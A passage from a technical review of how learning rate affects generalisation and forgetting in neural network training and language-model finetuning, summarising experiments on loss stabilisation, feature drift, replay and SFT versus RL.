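When the step is large enough, the training loss soon levels off well above zero because the parameters bounce from one side of a valley to the other. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) call this loss stabilisation in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. Staying in this phase longer does not lower the training loss, but it improves accuracy on new data after the learning rate drops and the network fits the training set. In one experiment with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10,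 the test error was 12% or 35% depending on the step size and its schedule.

Andriushchenko and colleagues base their explanation on label noise. They show that for squared error, an SGD step equals a full-batch step with label noise whose variance is proportional to the training loss. While the loss is stalled, the noise therefore persists, and so does the drift it causes. They conjecture that this drift shrinks whatever the network does not need to fit the training data, so that fewer neurons respond to each input.

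To test this, they measured the share of neurons in a layer that were active for a typical training input, counting neurons whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. In a 100-layer network, this share was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. On CIFAR-100, the test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

A smaller experiment comes closer to a matched-loss comparison. Networks with ten neurons in each hidden layer were trained on 50 examples labelled by a network with two neurons per layer. Every run ended at a training loss of about 0.001, but the runs that spent longer at a large step size had lower test loss and sparser features.

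Andriushchenko and colleagues say it remains open whether sparser features cause the lower error on natural images. They also found that, in a one-dimensional problem, the largest steps simplified the network so much that it could no longer fit all the training points.

### How large is large enough

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, looked for the best starting rate. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a constant rate, then either continued at a small rate or averaged the parameters from several later points in the run. They call the two stages pre-training and fine-tuning, although both use the same images. In networks with normalisation layers, the effective step size depends on the size of the weights, so they kept that size fixed in the main experiments.

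They sort constant learning rates into three regimes. At low rates, training converges to a minimum. At medium rates, the loss levels off and fluctuates, as in loss stabilisation. At high rates, the network does no better than guessing. The convergence threshold is the learning rate that separates the low and medium regimes, and it shifts somewhat with the length of training. The stability threshold, by contrast, is a sharpness.

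Only initial learning rates in a narrow band just above the convergence threshold consistently gave the best results. After starting in this band, every small second-stage rate led to about the same accuracy, and the solutions lay close together, with almost no rise in error along the straight line between them. Starting in the low regime gave lower accuracy, and reducing the rate afterwards hardly changed it. Starting far above the band also gave lower accuracy, unless the rate then fell gradually through the band.

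These findings mostly held in ordinary training with momentum, weight decay and random image augmentation, where the best runs reached about 95%. This was no worse than a standard schedule, but standard schedules start with a high learning rate and lower it gradually, so they pass through the best range without anyone having to find it.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task with 16 features, each sufficient to identify the class. Networks that started with low learning rates learned all the features poorly, while those that started in the best band relied on a few and were more accurate. On CIFAR-10, networks from the best band relied mainly on patterns of intermediate fineness rather than on background colour or coarse shapes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that this conflicts with the idea that large steps lead networks to rely on patterns that are easy to fit,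 because these networks used more complex patterns that predicted the class better.

Other experiments also suggest that an intermediate learning rate often gives the lowest test error. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes a trade-off in which small rates favour solutions with small weights and large rates favour flat ones. Above a critical rate, raising the rate further generally makes the solution flatter but its weights larger.

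In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.05 on MNIST lowered a measure of sharpness from 73,102 to 168 and raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%. At a rate of 0.1, accuracy fell to 97.7% and sharpness rose again. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.1 gave a flat solution with poor accuracy because training was unstable. Each result comes from a single run.

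### What can replace the large step

If a large step acts as a hidden regulariser, an explicit one should be able to replace it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this for minibatch noise by training ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step. With standard settings, this full-batch training reached 75.42% accuracy on new images, compared with 95.70% for minibatch training. Training for ten times as many passes raised full-batch accuracy to 87.36%, and limiting the length of each step raised it to 93.85%. They then added the penalty on squared batch gradients that Smith and colleagues had derived and doubled the learning rate, which raised accuracy to 95.68%.

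So an explicit penalty can replace minibatch noise, but Geiping and colleagues still used large steps. Doubling the learning rate helped with the penalty and hurt slightly without it. Smith and colleagues provide better evidence that a penalty can substitute for large steps, because the same penalty improved a network they trained at a small learning rate.

An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights does not seem to be enough to reproduce the benefit of large learning rates. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained image networks at small and large rates, then lowered the rate to the same final value in every run. Runs with the same weight decay ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same regularised loss, but the large-rate runs had lower test error.

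According to D'Angelo and colleagues, weight decay helps in a different way. With cross-entropy, a network that already classifies its training data correctly can keep reducing the loss by enlarging its weights, which also makes the gradient noise fade. Weight decay stops this growth, so the loss stalls and the noise continues. Weight decay and a large learning rate work together, and test error is lowest at an intermediate value of their product.

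Barsbey and colleagues compared the learning rate with batch size, momentum, two weight penalties, a loss that emphasises difficult examples and an optimiser that searches for flat minima. Large learning rates matched or outperformed each of these at combining robustness to shortcuts with compressibility, and adding a weight penalty could improve the results further.

Tuning can also produce differences as large as those researchers attribute to step size. When Geiping and colleagues trained without randomly altering the images, new settings for minibatch SGD raised its accuracy from 84.32% to 90.07%. That gain is slightly larger than the gap between large and small rates in Li and colleagues' first experiment, where the small rate was a scaled-down version of the standard one.

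### A flatter solution that fails on longer sequences

*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) gives an example in which the large-step solution is worse. Kamber and Parhi trained linear recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory by multiplying it by a matrix. Each network's memory was large enough that all solutions with minimal training loss made the same predictions up to the training length (4, 8 or 16 steps) and could differ only on longer sequences.

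They trained each network with full-batch gradient descent until its loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of the minimum, then tested it on sequences of 10,000 steps. Networks trained at rates high enough to reach the edge of stability made larger errors on long sequences than those trained at lower rates. Among the networks that reached the edge, higher rates increased the errors further, even though higher rates lead to flatter solutions.

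The high-rate networks had memory matrices with larger eigenvalues, and an eigenvalue determines how long the effect of an input lasts. After 100 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks the effect to about 0.00003 of its size, while an eigenvalue of 1.01 makes it grow 2.7-fold, and about 21,000-fold after 1,000 steps. Over 16 steps, the rest of the network can compensate for this, so the problem does not show up in the training loss. Kamber and Parhi hypothesise that flat solutions tend to have larger eigenvalues. In earlier experiments with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, large rates instead improved results on longer inputs.

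### Why a pretrained start changes the argument

The case for large steps depends on whether the layers that small steps barely change already hold useful features. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that small steps left the early and middle layers of image networks very close to their random starting values. This is a disadvantage in training from scratch, because the network then has to classify images with random features. In finetuning, the same layers start with features learned in pretraining, so keeping them may be an advantage.

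The sparsity that large steps produce could do harm in finetuning. If noise shrinks whatever the training data do not require, then in a network that starts from random parameters it mostly removes features that serve no purpose. In a base model, it could also remove features that the finetuning data never use but other abilities depend on. Training from scratch does not carry this risk, because there are no earlier abilities to lose.

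The noise mechanism may also be weaker in finetuning. The image networks in these experiments were trained on the same data many times, whereas large language models are trained on most of their pretraining data about once, as D'Angelo and colleagues point out. They found that weight decay had no regularising effect in that setting and only helped to lower the training loss and keep training stable. SFT also usually makes few passes, so its loss may not stall for long.

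Even so, some benefits of large steps carry over to a pretrained start. When Barsbey and colleagues finetuned a transformer pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, higher learning rates again made it more robust to shortcuts in the new dataset. Those results concern only the new task, not how well the transformer could still classify ImageNet photographs.

Part of Li and colleagues' proof bears more directly on retention. After the rate drops, their network has to memorise the three-point pattern without losing the noisy pattern it has already learned. The proof that it succeeds depends on small steps barely changing which neurons are active. Pretraining could be seen as the large-rate phase and finetuning as the small-rate phase that follows. The comparison is imperfect because both phases use the same data in their setting, so forgetting the noisy pattern still raises the loss. In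 finetuning the data change, and forgetting earlier patterns no longer raises the loss.

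## The case for small steps in finetuning: less drift from the base model

If lower learning rates preserve pretrained features, they should also preserve the abilities that depend on those features, and finetuning experiments on language models suggest that they do.

### What a higher learning rate costs

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, measured the cost on three language models of three to four billion parameters. They trained each model for 20 passes on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculation problems with worked solutions, at a learning rate of either 10⁻⁶ or 5 × 10⁻⁶. They then tested it on new MedCalc problems and on general skills. The general score averages tests of instruction following, school mathematics and, for the two Qwen models, programming. All scores are out of 100:

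| Model | MedCalc, 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, 10⁻⁶ | General, 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

On average, the models trained at the higher rate scored 2.4 points higher on MedCalc and 31 points lower on general skills. Gemma3-4B did worse on both.

The lowest learning rate isn't always the best. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 395,000 mathematics problems, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance, and at 5 × 10⁻⁷ the model learned less mathematics. Higher rates did less harm on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense than on tests of mathematics and programming, possibly because multiple-choice answers are short.

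Other experiments also found more forgetting at higher learning rates. Joshi and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B for two passes at a range of rates and found that higher ones could improve the new task but substantially damaged earlier abilities. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After finetuning on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP kept 55.0% of its original accuracy on another task at the lowest of four rates and 3.7% at the highest.

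These results show that the learning rate matters in practice, but not that different learning rates produce different models at the same training loss. Lin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score from each run, and those checkpoints may have had different training losses.

### Four models at equal training loss

Rofin and colleagues made the matched-loss comparison by finetuning the one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3 on Anthropic-HH. This dataset contains pairs of chatbot responses with one marked as better, and they trained only on the better ones. They used AdamW with no weight decay and a batch size of 256.

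The learning rate rose over the first 20 steps and then stayed constant, so a decay schedule could not explain any difference. A constant rate also removes the need to fix a run's length in advance. Rofin and colleagues checked the loss on held-out examples every 500 steps and ended a run after three checks without improvement or after 30,000 steps.

Their general-capability score is the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense (ARC-easy, ARC-challenge, SciQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). Each question came with five solved examples, and the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability after adjusting for length.

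Finetuning lowered this score in every model. At the same training loss, runs with higher learning rates scored lower. Rofin and colleagues report this ordering but not the size of the gap. If the multiple-choice result of Lin and colleagues carries over, Rofin and colleagues' six tests would show a smaller gap than tests of mathematics or programming.

Repeating the experiment on Tülu 3, the instruction dataset used to train the models of the same name, gave a similar ordering, but the curves of score against loss were mostly flat. The models lost some general ability at the start of finetuning and then stayed stable while the training loss continued to fall, so the loss at which one compares the runs matters little on this dataset.

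Rofin and colleagues argue that the gap can't simply come from some runs having moved further from the base model, since all of them reached the same loss. But runs with the same loss can be at different distances from the base model, so distance has to be measured separately. In the earlier example with one sharp and one flat direction, two runs with nearly the same loss ended 0.78 and 1.09 from their starting point.

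### Measuring feature drift

Rofin and colleagues measured drift in the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. For a given layer, they recorded this vector for many tokens, in both the base model and the finetuned one. Each model gives a matrix X with one row per token, from which they subtract the average row. A singular value decomposition of X finds the k directions along which the vectors vary most. These directions form the rows of a matrix Q, and the mean principal angle compares the two sets:

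MPA = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ)

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. The angle is zero if both models use the same k-dimensional subspace, and it grows as the subspaces diverge.

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and k is 2. The base model uses the first and second axes. The finetuned model uses the first axis and a direction tilted 30 degrees from the second axis towards the third. The singular values are 1 and 0.87, the angles are 0 and 30 degrees, and their mean is 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. If finetuning had rotated the two directions within their own plane, the measure would be zero. The measure also misses changes in the strength of a feature and changes outside the k main directions, so it is a proxy for feature drift.

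In the four models, the angle grew as finetuning continued, and at any fixed training loss it was larger for higher learning rates. Rofin and colleagues also tried CKA, a common measure of similarity between representations, but found it too noisy to be useful.

They checked the result on Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors down into thousands of features, few of them active at once. They used published autoencoders with 16,000 features for each of four layers and calculated the distance between the feature values of the base and finetuned models. This distance correlated almost perfectly with the mean principal angle and was again larger for higher learning rates at equal loss. Because the same autoencoder is applied to both models, this check can detect changes in the old features but may miss features that finetuning created.

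Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found a related rotation in the weights themselves. They finetuned LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on tasks such as combining four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the altered test. Accuracy on the altered test peaked early and then fell, even though the loss on the original task kept improving.

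The decline correlated with rotations of the weight matrices' singular vectors, while the singular values hardly changed. This supports the idea that forgetting consists of rotating existing directions, but Jin and colleagues did not compare learning rates. Their models also declined slowly after the peak, whereas the decline on Tülu 3 was quick and followed by a long plateau.

### Why a larger step could cause more drift

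Finetuning has to change the model, so the useful quantity is the drift per unit of loss removed. Rofin and colleagues found that in OLMo 1 the angle grew fastest at the start of finetuning, and that the ordering of the learning rates by angle appeared early, when the runs still had similar losses. They examined the drift per unit of loss for each of the first 100 updates by placing the model at points between the old parameters and the new ones and measuring the loss and the angle at each point.

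On average, the angle grew in proportion to the distance covered, while the loss fell steeply at first and then flattened. Doubling the step therefore about doubled the drift but less than doubled the reduction in loss.

A simple formula shows the size of this effect. Suppose a step of size α causes a drift of α and removes a loss of α − ½α². This is what happens on the one-parameter loss ½x² when a run starts at x = 1:

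| Step size α | Loss removed | Drift per unit of loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 1.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 4 |

The last column equals 1/(1 − α/2). For a loss with a different curvature, α stands for the learning rate times the curvature. The ratio grows without limit as the learning rate approaches the stability threshold. It also grows with curvature, which would explain why Rofin and colleagues saw more drift per step in sharper pretraining checkpoints.

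At low α the ratio hardly changes, from 1.005 at α = 0.01 to 1.05 at α = 0.1, so lowering an already low rate would barely reduce drift. Marek and colleagues' low-rate runs, which seemed to follow a common path, fit this prediction.

### From one step to a whole run

Rofin and colleagues conclude that, over many steps, a run with a higher learning rate drifts further from the base model for the same total fall in loss. This conclusion doesn't follow from the single-step result alone.

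One condition is that the drift of the individual steps adds up. This holds if a step's drift is the change in the angle to the base model, since these changes sum to the final angle. If it is the angle between one model and the next, the sum is only an upper limit on the final angle, because a later step can turn the features back towards those of the base model.

In the one-parameter example, small steps don't keep their initial advantage. With α = 0.2, the distance moved per unit of loss removed rises from 1.11 to 1.39, 1.74 and 2.17 over the first four steps, because the slope flattens as x approaches the minimum. Over the whole run, the small steps reduce the loss by 0.5 and cover a distance of 1, exactly as the single step with α = 1 does. The first small step looked more efficient because the comparison covered only the steepest part of the slope.

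Convexity along each step is therefore not enough, and the runs must also pass through different points. In a model with many parameters, this happens for at least two reasons, one of which is that large steps bounce across the sharp directions. That is how the two runs mentioned above reached nearly equal losses at different distances.

The other reason is minibatch noise. If the gradient errors of n steps are independent, they add up to a random movement proportional to η√n. A run with ten times the learning rate and a tenth of the steps has about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much random movement. This movement does little to reduce the loss but can still rotate features.

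The optimiser could add to the drift at the start. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) approximates the early steps of Adam by moving each parameter up or down by η, according to the sign of its gradient. Under this approximation, one step moves a model with a billion parameters a distance of 0.32 at η = 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 at 10⁻⁴, however small the gradients are. This fits with the angles separating early, while the losses were still similar.

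These mechanisms are plausible, but Rofin and colleagues did not test them separately. Their main finding doesn't depend on the step-by-step argument, because they measured the angle between the base and finetuned models throughout each run.

### Limits on how much a model can forget

Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a theory of the model's output probabilities. They approximate a training step as moving these probabilities a fraction λ of the way, on a logarithmic scale, to those in the finetuning data. A lower learning rate means a smaller λ. If the model gives the right token a probability of 10% and its probability in the data is 90%, a step with λ = 0.1 raises the model's probability to about 15%, and a step with λ = 0.5 raises it to 50%.

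They prove that, for a fixed improvement Δ on the finetuning data, the loss on the older data rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. If Δ, k₁ and k₂ are all 1, this limit is 1.5 for λ = 0.5, 1.1 for λ = 0.1 and 1 for a vanishing λ. Smaller steps can remove the second term but not the first. The second term arises partly for the reason in the table above: a larger step gains less per unit of movement, so reaching Δ takes more movement in total.

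The result gives only an upper limit on forgetting. This limit may be far above the actual amount, because the proof applies the slowest rate of progress at any point in the run to every step.

The theory explains one exception. Lin and colleagues show that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens (those the model gives a low probability) per training example. A quarter as many hard tokens would therefore allow a step twice as large. This agrees with their experiments on ESCI, a dataset for judging how well products match shoppers' searches. When the training examples contained only the correct label, without written-out reasoning, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ preserved general abilities about as well as 10⁻⁶.

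*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* derives a limit for a single step of SGD. If L is the loss on the current batch, the loss on old tasks rises by at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

The argument is that a step changes the model's answers on old tasks at most in proportion to its length. That length is the learning rate η times the size of the gradient, and for cross-entropy the size of the gradient is at most a constant times √L, where L is the loss.

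The first term mostly cancels in a matched-loss comparison, so it is a weaker argument for small steps than it first appears. If a run halves η and takes twice as many steps through the same losses, the first term adds up to the same total and only the second term halves. The formula does suggest that the early steps, when the loss is high, are the riskiest.

The experiments in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* support this. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors, and measured forgetting as the average change on four general tests:

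| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard finetuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| Rate inversely proportional to √L | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

The third method takes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones later. It taught the model the facts as well as standard finetuning did, without the forgetting. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar, with an average change of −1.2 points instead of −9.0. The small fixed rate reduced performance on the new task far more than it did in the MedCalc experiments, possibly because the invented facts were entirely new to the model.

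### A diagonal network that starts from pretrained weights

Rofin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a diagonal linear network, where it is easy to see which features a run keeps. The weight on each of 100 input features is a product uᵢvᵢ. The network starts with pretrained weights on features 23 to 66, and the finetuning task depends on features 0 to 45. The two tasks therefore share features 23 to 45, and features 46 to 66 matter only to pretraining. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the finetuning data exactly.

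The network was trained with minibatch SGD at either a small or a large step size until the training loss was close to zero. The small-step runs stayed closer to the pretrained weights. The large-step runs lost much more of the weight on the features needed only for pretraining.

Minibatch noise alone can produce this loss. Suppose the two factors of a weight are equal. A step on an example with input x and error r then multiplies the weight by (1 − ηrx)². If ηrx is 0.1 on one step and −0.1 on the next, the multipliers are 0.81 and 1.21, which leaves the weight 2% smaller even though the two pushes were equal and opposite. With five times the step size, the multipliers are 0.25 and 2.25, and the weight shrinks by 44%. Ten small steps have the same total step size as two large ones but shrink the weight by only 10%. If the feature helps fit the finetuning data, later steps restore its weight.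 Otherwise, the weight stays small.

Rofin and colleagues also compared two runs with the same step size but different starting sharpness, which they approximated by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The run that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more. They explain both results with Even and colleagues' theory, in which large steps act like a smaller initial scale and push training towards the rich regime.

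The example also helps reconcile the cases for small and large steps. The correct finetuning weights are zero on features 46 to 66, so a run that forgets those features ends closer to them. That run should predict new finetuning examples better than the small-step run, even though both fit the training data. Forgetting is a drawback here only because someone still wants the old features.

### How lazy finetuning is

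Rofin and colleagues interpret the small angles at low learning rates as a sign of the lazy regime, but they did not test whether those runs meet its stricter definition. Malladi and colleagues adapted that definition to finetuning and call it kernel behaviour. It requires the change in the network's output to be close to what its gradient predicts, as in a linear model, and the gradient for any given input to stay about the same as before finetuning.

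Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, an older language model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Eight of the tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, based on thresholds the researchers chose by hand. They also prove that finetuning should behave this way in very wide networks if the base model can already nearly solve the task. The wording of the task also mattered, because a natural sentence with a gap to fill is more like pretraining.

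On one of the other tasks, sorting news articles by topic, the linear approximation did almost as well as real finetuning. With 64 examples per class and Adam, finetuning reached 86.8% accuracy, and the better of two versions of the approximation reached 86.2%. Malladi and colleagues infer that a very small learning rate could have solved the task without leaving the lazy regime. But they used the larger rate that gave the best accuracy, and finetuning at that rate did not show kernel behaviour. In this case, choosing the rate only for performance on the new task moved the run out of the lazy regime for a gain of less than one percentage point.

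The main experiments with RoBERTa used at most a few hundred examples per task, so they give little evidence about how long a modern SFT run, with millions or billions of tokens, can stay in the lazy regime.

### Drift that small steps cannot prevent

Even an infinitely small learning rate can damage pretrained features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared finetuning all the layers of an image model with linear probing, which trains a new output layer and leaves the rest unchanged. Across ten datasets, finetuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on images like the training images (85% versus 83%), but lower accuracy on images of a different kind (59% versus 66%).

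The explanation applies to gradient flow. Suppose a model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b is the pretrained feature and v is a new output weight. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, b = (1, 1), and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the model only needs to learn v = 2. But the finetuning data contain only one example, with input (1, 0) and target 2.

Linear probing changes only v, which reaches 2, and the model is then correct for every input. Finetuning from v = 0 changes both v and b₁ but not b₂, because x₂ is zero in the training example. Gradient flow keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1, as in the product problem, and ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The product vb₁ is 2, so the model fits its training example, but it predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for the new input (0, 1).

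Kumar and colleagues say a feature is distorted when finetuning leaves it suited only to inputs like those in the training data. Smaller steps can't prevent this, since their calculation already assumes infinitely small ones. In their theory, stopping early doesn't help either.

Starting with a good output layer does help. In the example, a run that starts at v = 2 has no error, so training changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training the output layer first and then finetuning the whole model. Compared with ordinary finetuning, this raised accuracy by 1% on familiar images and 10% on unfamiliar ones, and the internal features changed 10 to 100 times less.

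SFT is closer to this two-stage method, because a language model's output layer is pretrained with the rest of the network. In their experiments, Rofin and colleagues added only a few tokens, which mark the turns of a conversation. Distortion should therefore be milder in SFT than in image models with a random output layer. But the layers still adjust together to fit the new data, so some forgetting may remain at any step size, which is consistent with the term k₁Δ in the limit of Lin and colleagues.

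## Is it really the step size? Capacity, training objective, step count and optimiser as rival explanations

A rival cause can explain the gap between high-rate and low-rate finetuning runs only if it changes along with the learning rate. A model with no spare capacity, or one trained on badly chosen text, may lose old abilities at any step size, so neither problem by itself explains why the rate makes a difference. Step count does change with the rate, because a lower-rate run needs more steps to reach the same loss, and often more passes through the data. Experimenters often change the batch size at the same time.

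### Models with no room left

The capacity explanation starts from how much a network can store. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for transformers. The most compute-efficient pretraining uses 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use up to 60,000. Such a model may have filled its storage by the end of pretraining.

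Marek and colleagues trained models with six million parameters on mixtures of English and Spanish until the loss stopped falling. None reached a low loss on both languages. Because these models were trained on both languages together, their losses roughly mark the best a model of this size can do, whatever the learning rate. They then finetuned two models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on older text. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the one pretrained on 17,000 improved at one language only by getting worse at the other.

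Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones also forgot less by the time they reached a fixed Spanish loss. With a strong penalty on forgetting, the small or heavily pretrained models had not reached that loss after 100 passes through the data.

Capacity does not explain the effect of the learning rate, however, because a base model has the same capacity at every rate. In the matched-loss runs described earlier, Marek and colleagues set the same target loss for both languages, 3.2 nats per token, or a typical probability of about 4% for the right token. Lower rates led to less forgetting, both with and without a penalty on old text. The gains levelled off once learning rate times step count became constant, after which lowering the rate only made the run longer. Capacity may explain some of the forgetting that remained.

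A rough calculation suggests that capacity matters little for many ordinary finetuning jobs. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters stores at least 14 billion bits. One of the chemistry datasets in this debate has 2,674 training examples. If each added 10,000 bits of new information, a generous estimate, the total would be 27 million bits, or 0.2% of the model's storage. A new language is a much larger addition, relative to model size, for a model with six million parameters.

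Results on larger models agree with this. Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and again found that settings with similar gains on the new task could cause severe forgetting or almost none. Marek and colleagues worked mostly with models of up to 46 million parameters and estimated capacity only indirectly, from model size and pretraining loss.

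Comparison with the jointly trained models can separate the effect of capacity from that of step size. If a finetuned model is worse at English than a jointly trained model with the same Spanish loss, it has forgotten more than its capacity required. Measuring this excess at several learning rates would show how much forgetting comes from the optimiser.

### High rates with replay

Marek and colleagues also found a way to finetune at high rates with little forgetting. They added a second term to the loss:

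L = L_new + λ L_replay

The replay term, with strength λ, keeps the model's predictions on old text from drifting, and the base model can write this text itself. With replay, a run could take large steps and reach the target Spanish loss much sooner, without the forgetting that large steps otherwise caused.

When large steps disturb a feature that isn't needed to fit the new data, ordinary SFT has no gradient to restore it, and neither does the diagonal network. Replay provides one by including old data in training. A low learning rate therefore seems to substitute implicitly for an explicit penalty on forgetting, and it matters less when training includes such a penalty.

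A low learning rate only partly substitutes for replay. When Marek and colleagues finetuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text at a low rate of 10⁻⁵, the model still forgot some of its pretraining, while replay prevented most of the forgetting.

The form of the replay term also mattered. They finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, without Llama's original pretraining text. When they used another model's pretraining text and penalised only changes in Llama's predictions, Llama forgot almost nothing. When they trained Llama to predict that text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because it then had a second new body of text to learn.

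### Text that the model did not write

In reinforcement learning (RL), unlike in SFT, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This is on-policy training, meaning that the model trains on its own current outputs. Several groups have argued that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a possible explanation. There are usually many ways to answer a question correctly, and RL favours the ones that the base model already uses. Suppose the base model gives answer A with probability 30%, B with 10% and C with 60%, and both A and B are correct. Under the paper's theorem, RL that rewards any correct answer would end at 75% for A and 25% for B, keeping their original 3:1 ratio. SFT on demonstrations that always give B would end at 100% for B.

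The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The divergence is 0.92 for RL and 2.30 for SFT, so SFT changed the model's behaviour much more to reach the same accuracy. The theorem assumes a family of models that doesn't generally include neural networks.

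Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and pictures of clothes. They finetuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the digit task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. SFT forgot even less than RL when its labels were correct but as close as possible to the base model's answers. The fit was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71.

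In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) base their case on larger differences. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With SFT on answers from a larger model, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost 38.5 on other tasks. With GRPO, a common RL method, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. The model also forgot badly after SFT on answers it had written before training. It forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass, so avoiding forgetting seems to require answers from something close to the current model.

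Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the base model's own answers. At 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same score on the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two. If this held generally, no low-rate run could match a high-rate one on the new task, and changing the step size would give a worse trade-off between learning and forgetting than changing the objective.

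In *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) attribute forgetting to narrow finetuning data, which makes features that were nearly independent interfere with one another, and to a loss that rewards only one right token at a time. Two runs that differ only in learning rate share both the data and the loss, so these causes alone can't make one forget more than the other.

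### The same tests with smaller steps and batches

Joshi and colleagues reran several of these comparisons with different SFT settings. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose and call software tools. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, it scored 67.35% on the new task. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, it scored 1.03 points lower, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities.

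They also repeated four experiments by Chen and colleagues. The high-rate runs used rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ with batches of 128, and the low-rate runs used 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16 or 32. IFEval is a test of following instructions. Each cell shows the gain on the new task, then the change on older tasks, in percentage points:

| New task and model | SFT, high rate | SFT, low rate | GRPO |
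|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 8B | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| IFEval, Llama 8B | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| MMLU, Llama 1B | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| IFEval, Llama 1B | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Every SFT run trained on text that the model had not written, but the runs lost anywhere from 0 to 33 points on older abilities. On MMLU, the low-rate runs also learned more. Severe forgetting is therefore avoidable with off-policy text, and Chen and colleagues' low-rate test gave too pessimistic a result for at least some settings. That test used different training answers, which may explain part of the difference.

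This reply is weaker against Shenfeld and colleagues, whose SFT runs already covered learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 128. They compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, and SFT still forgot more than RL, most clearly in mathematics. Rates below 10⁻⁵ might have helped, but poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for their result.

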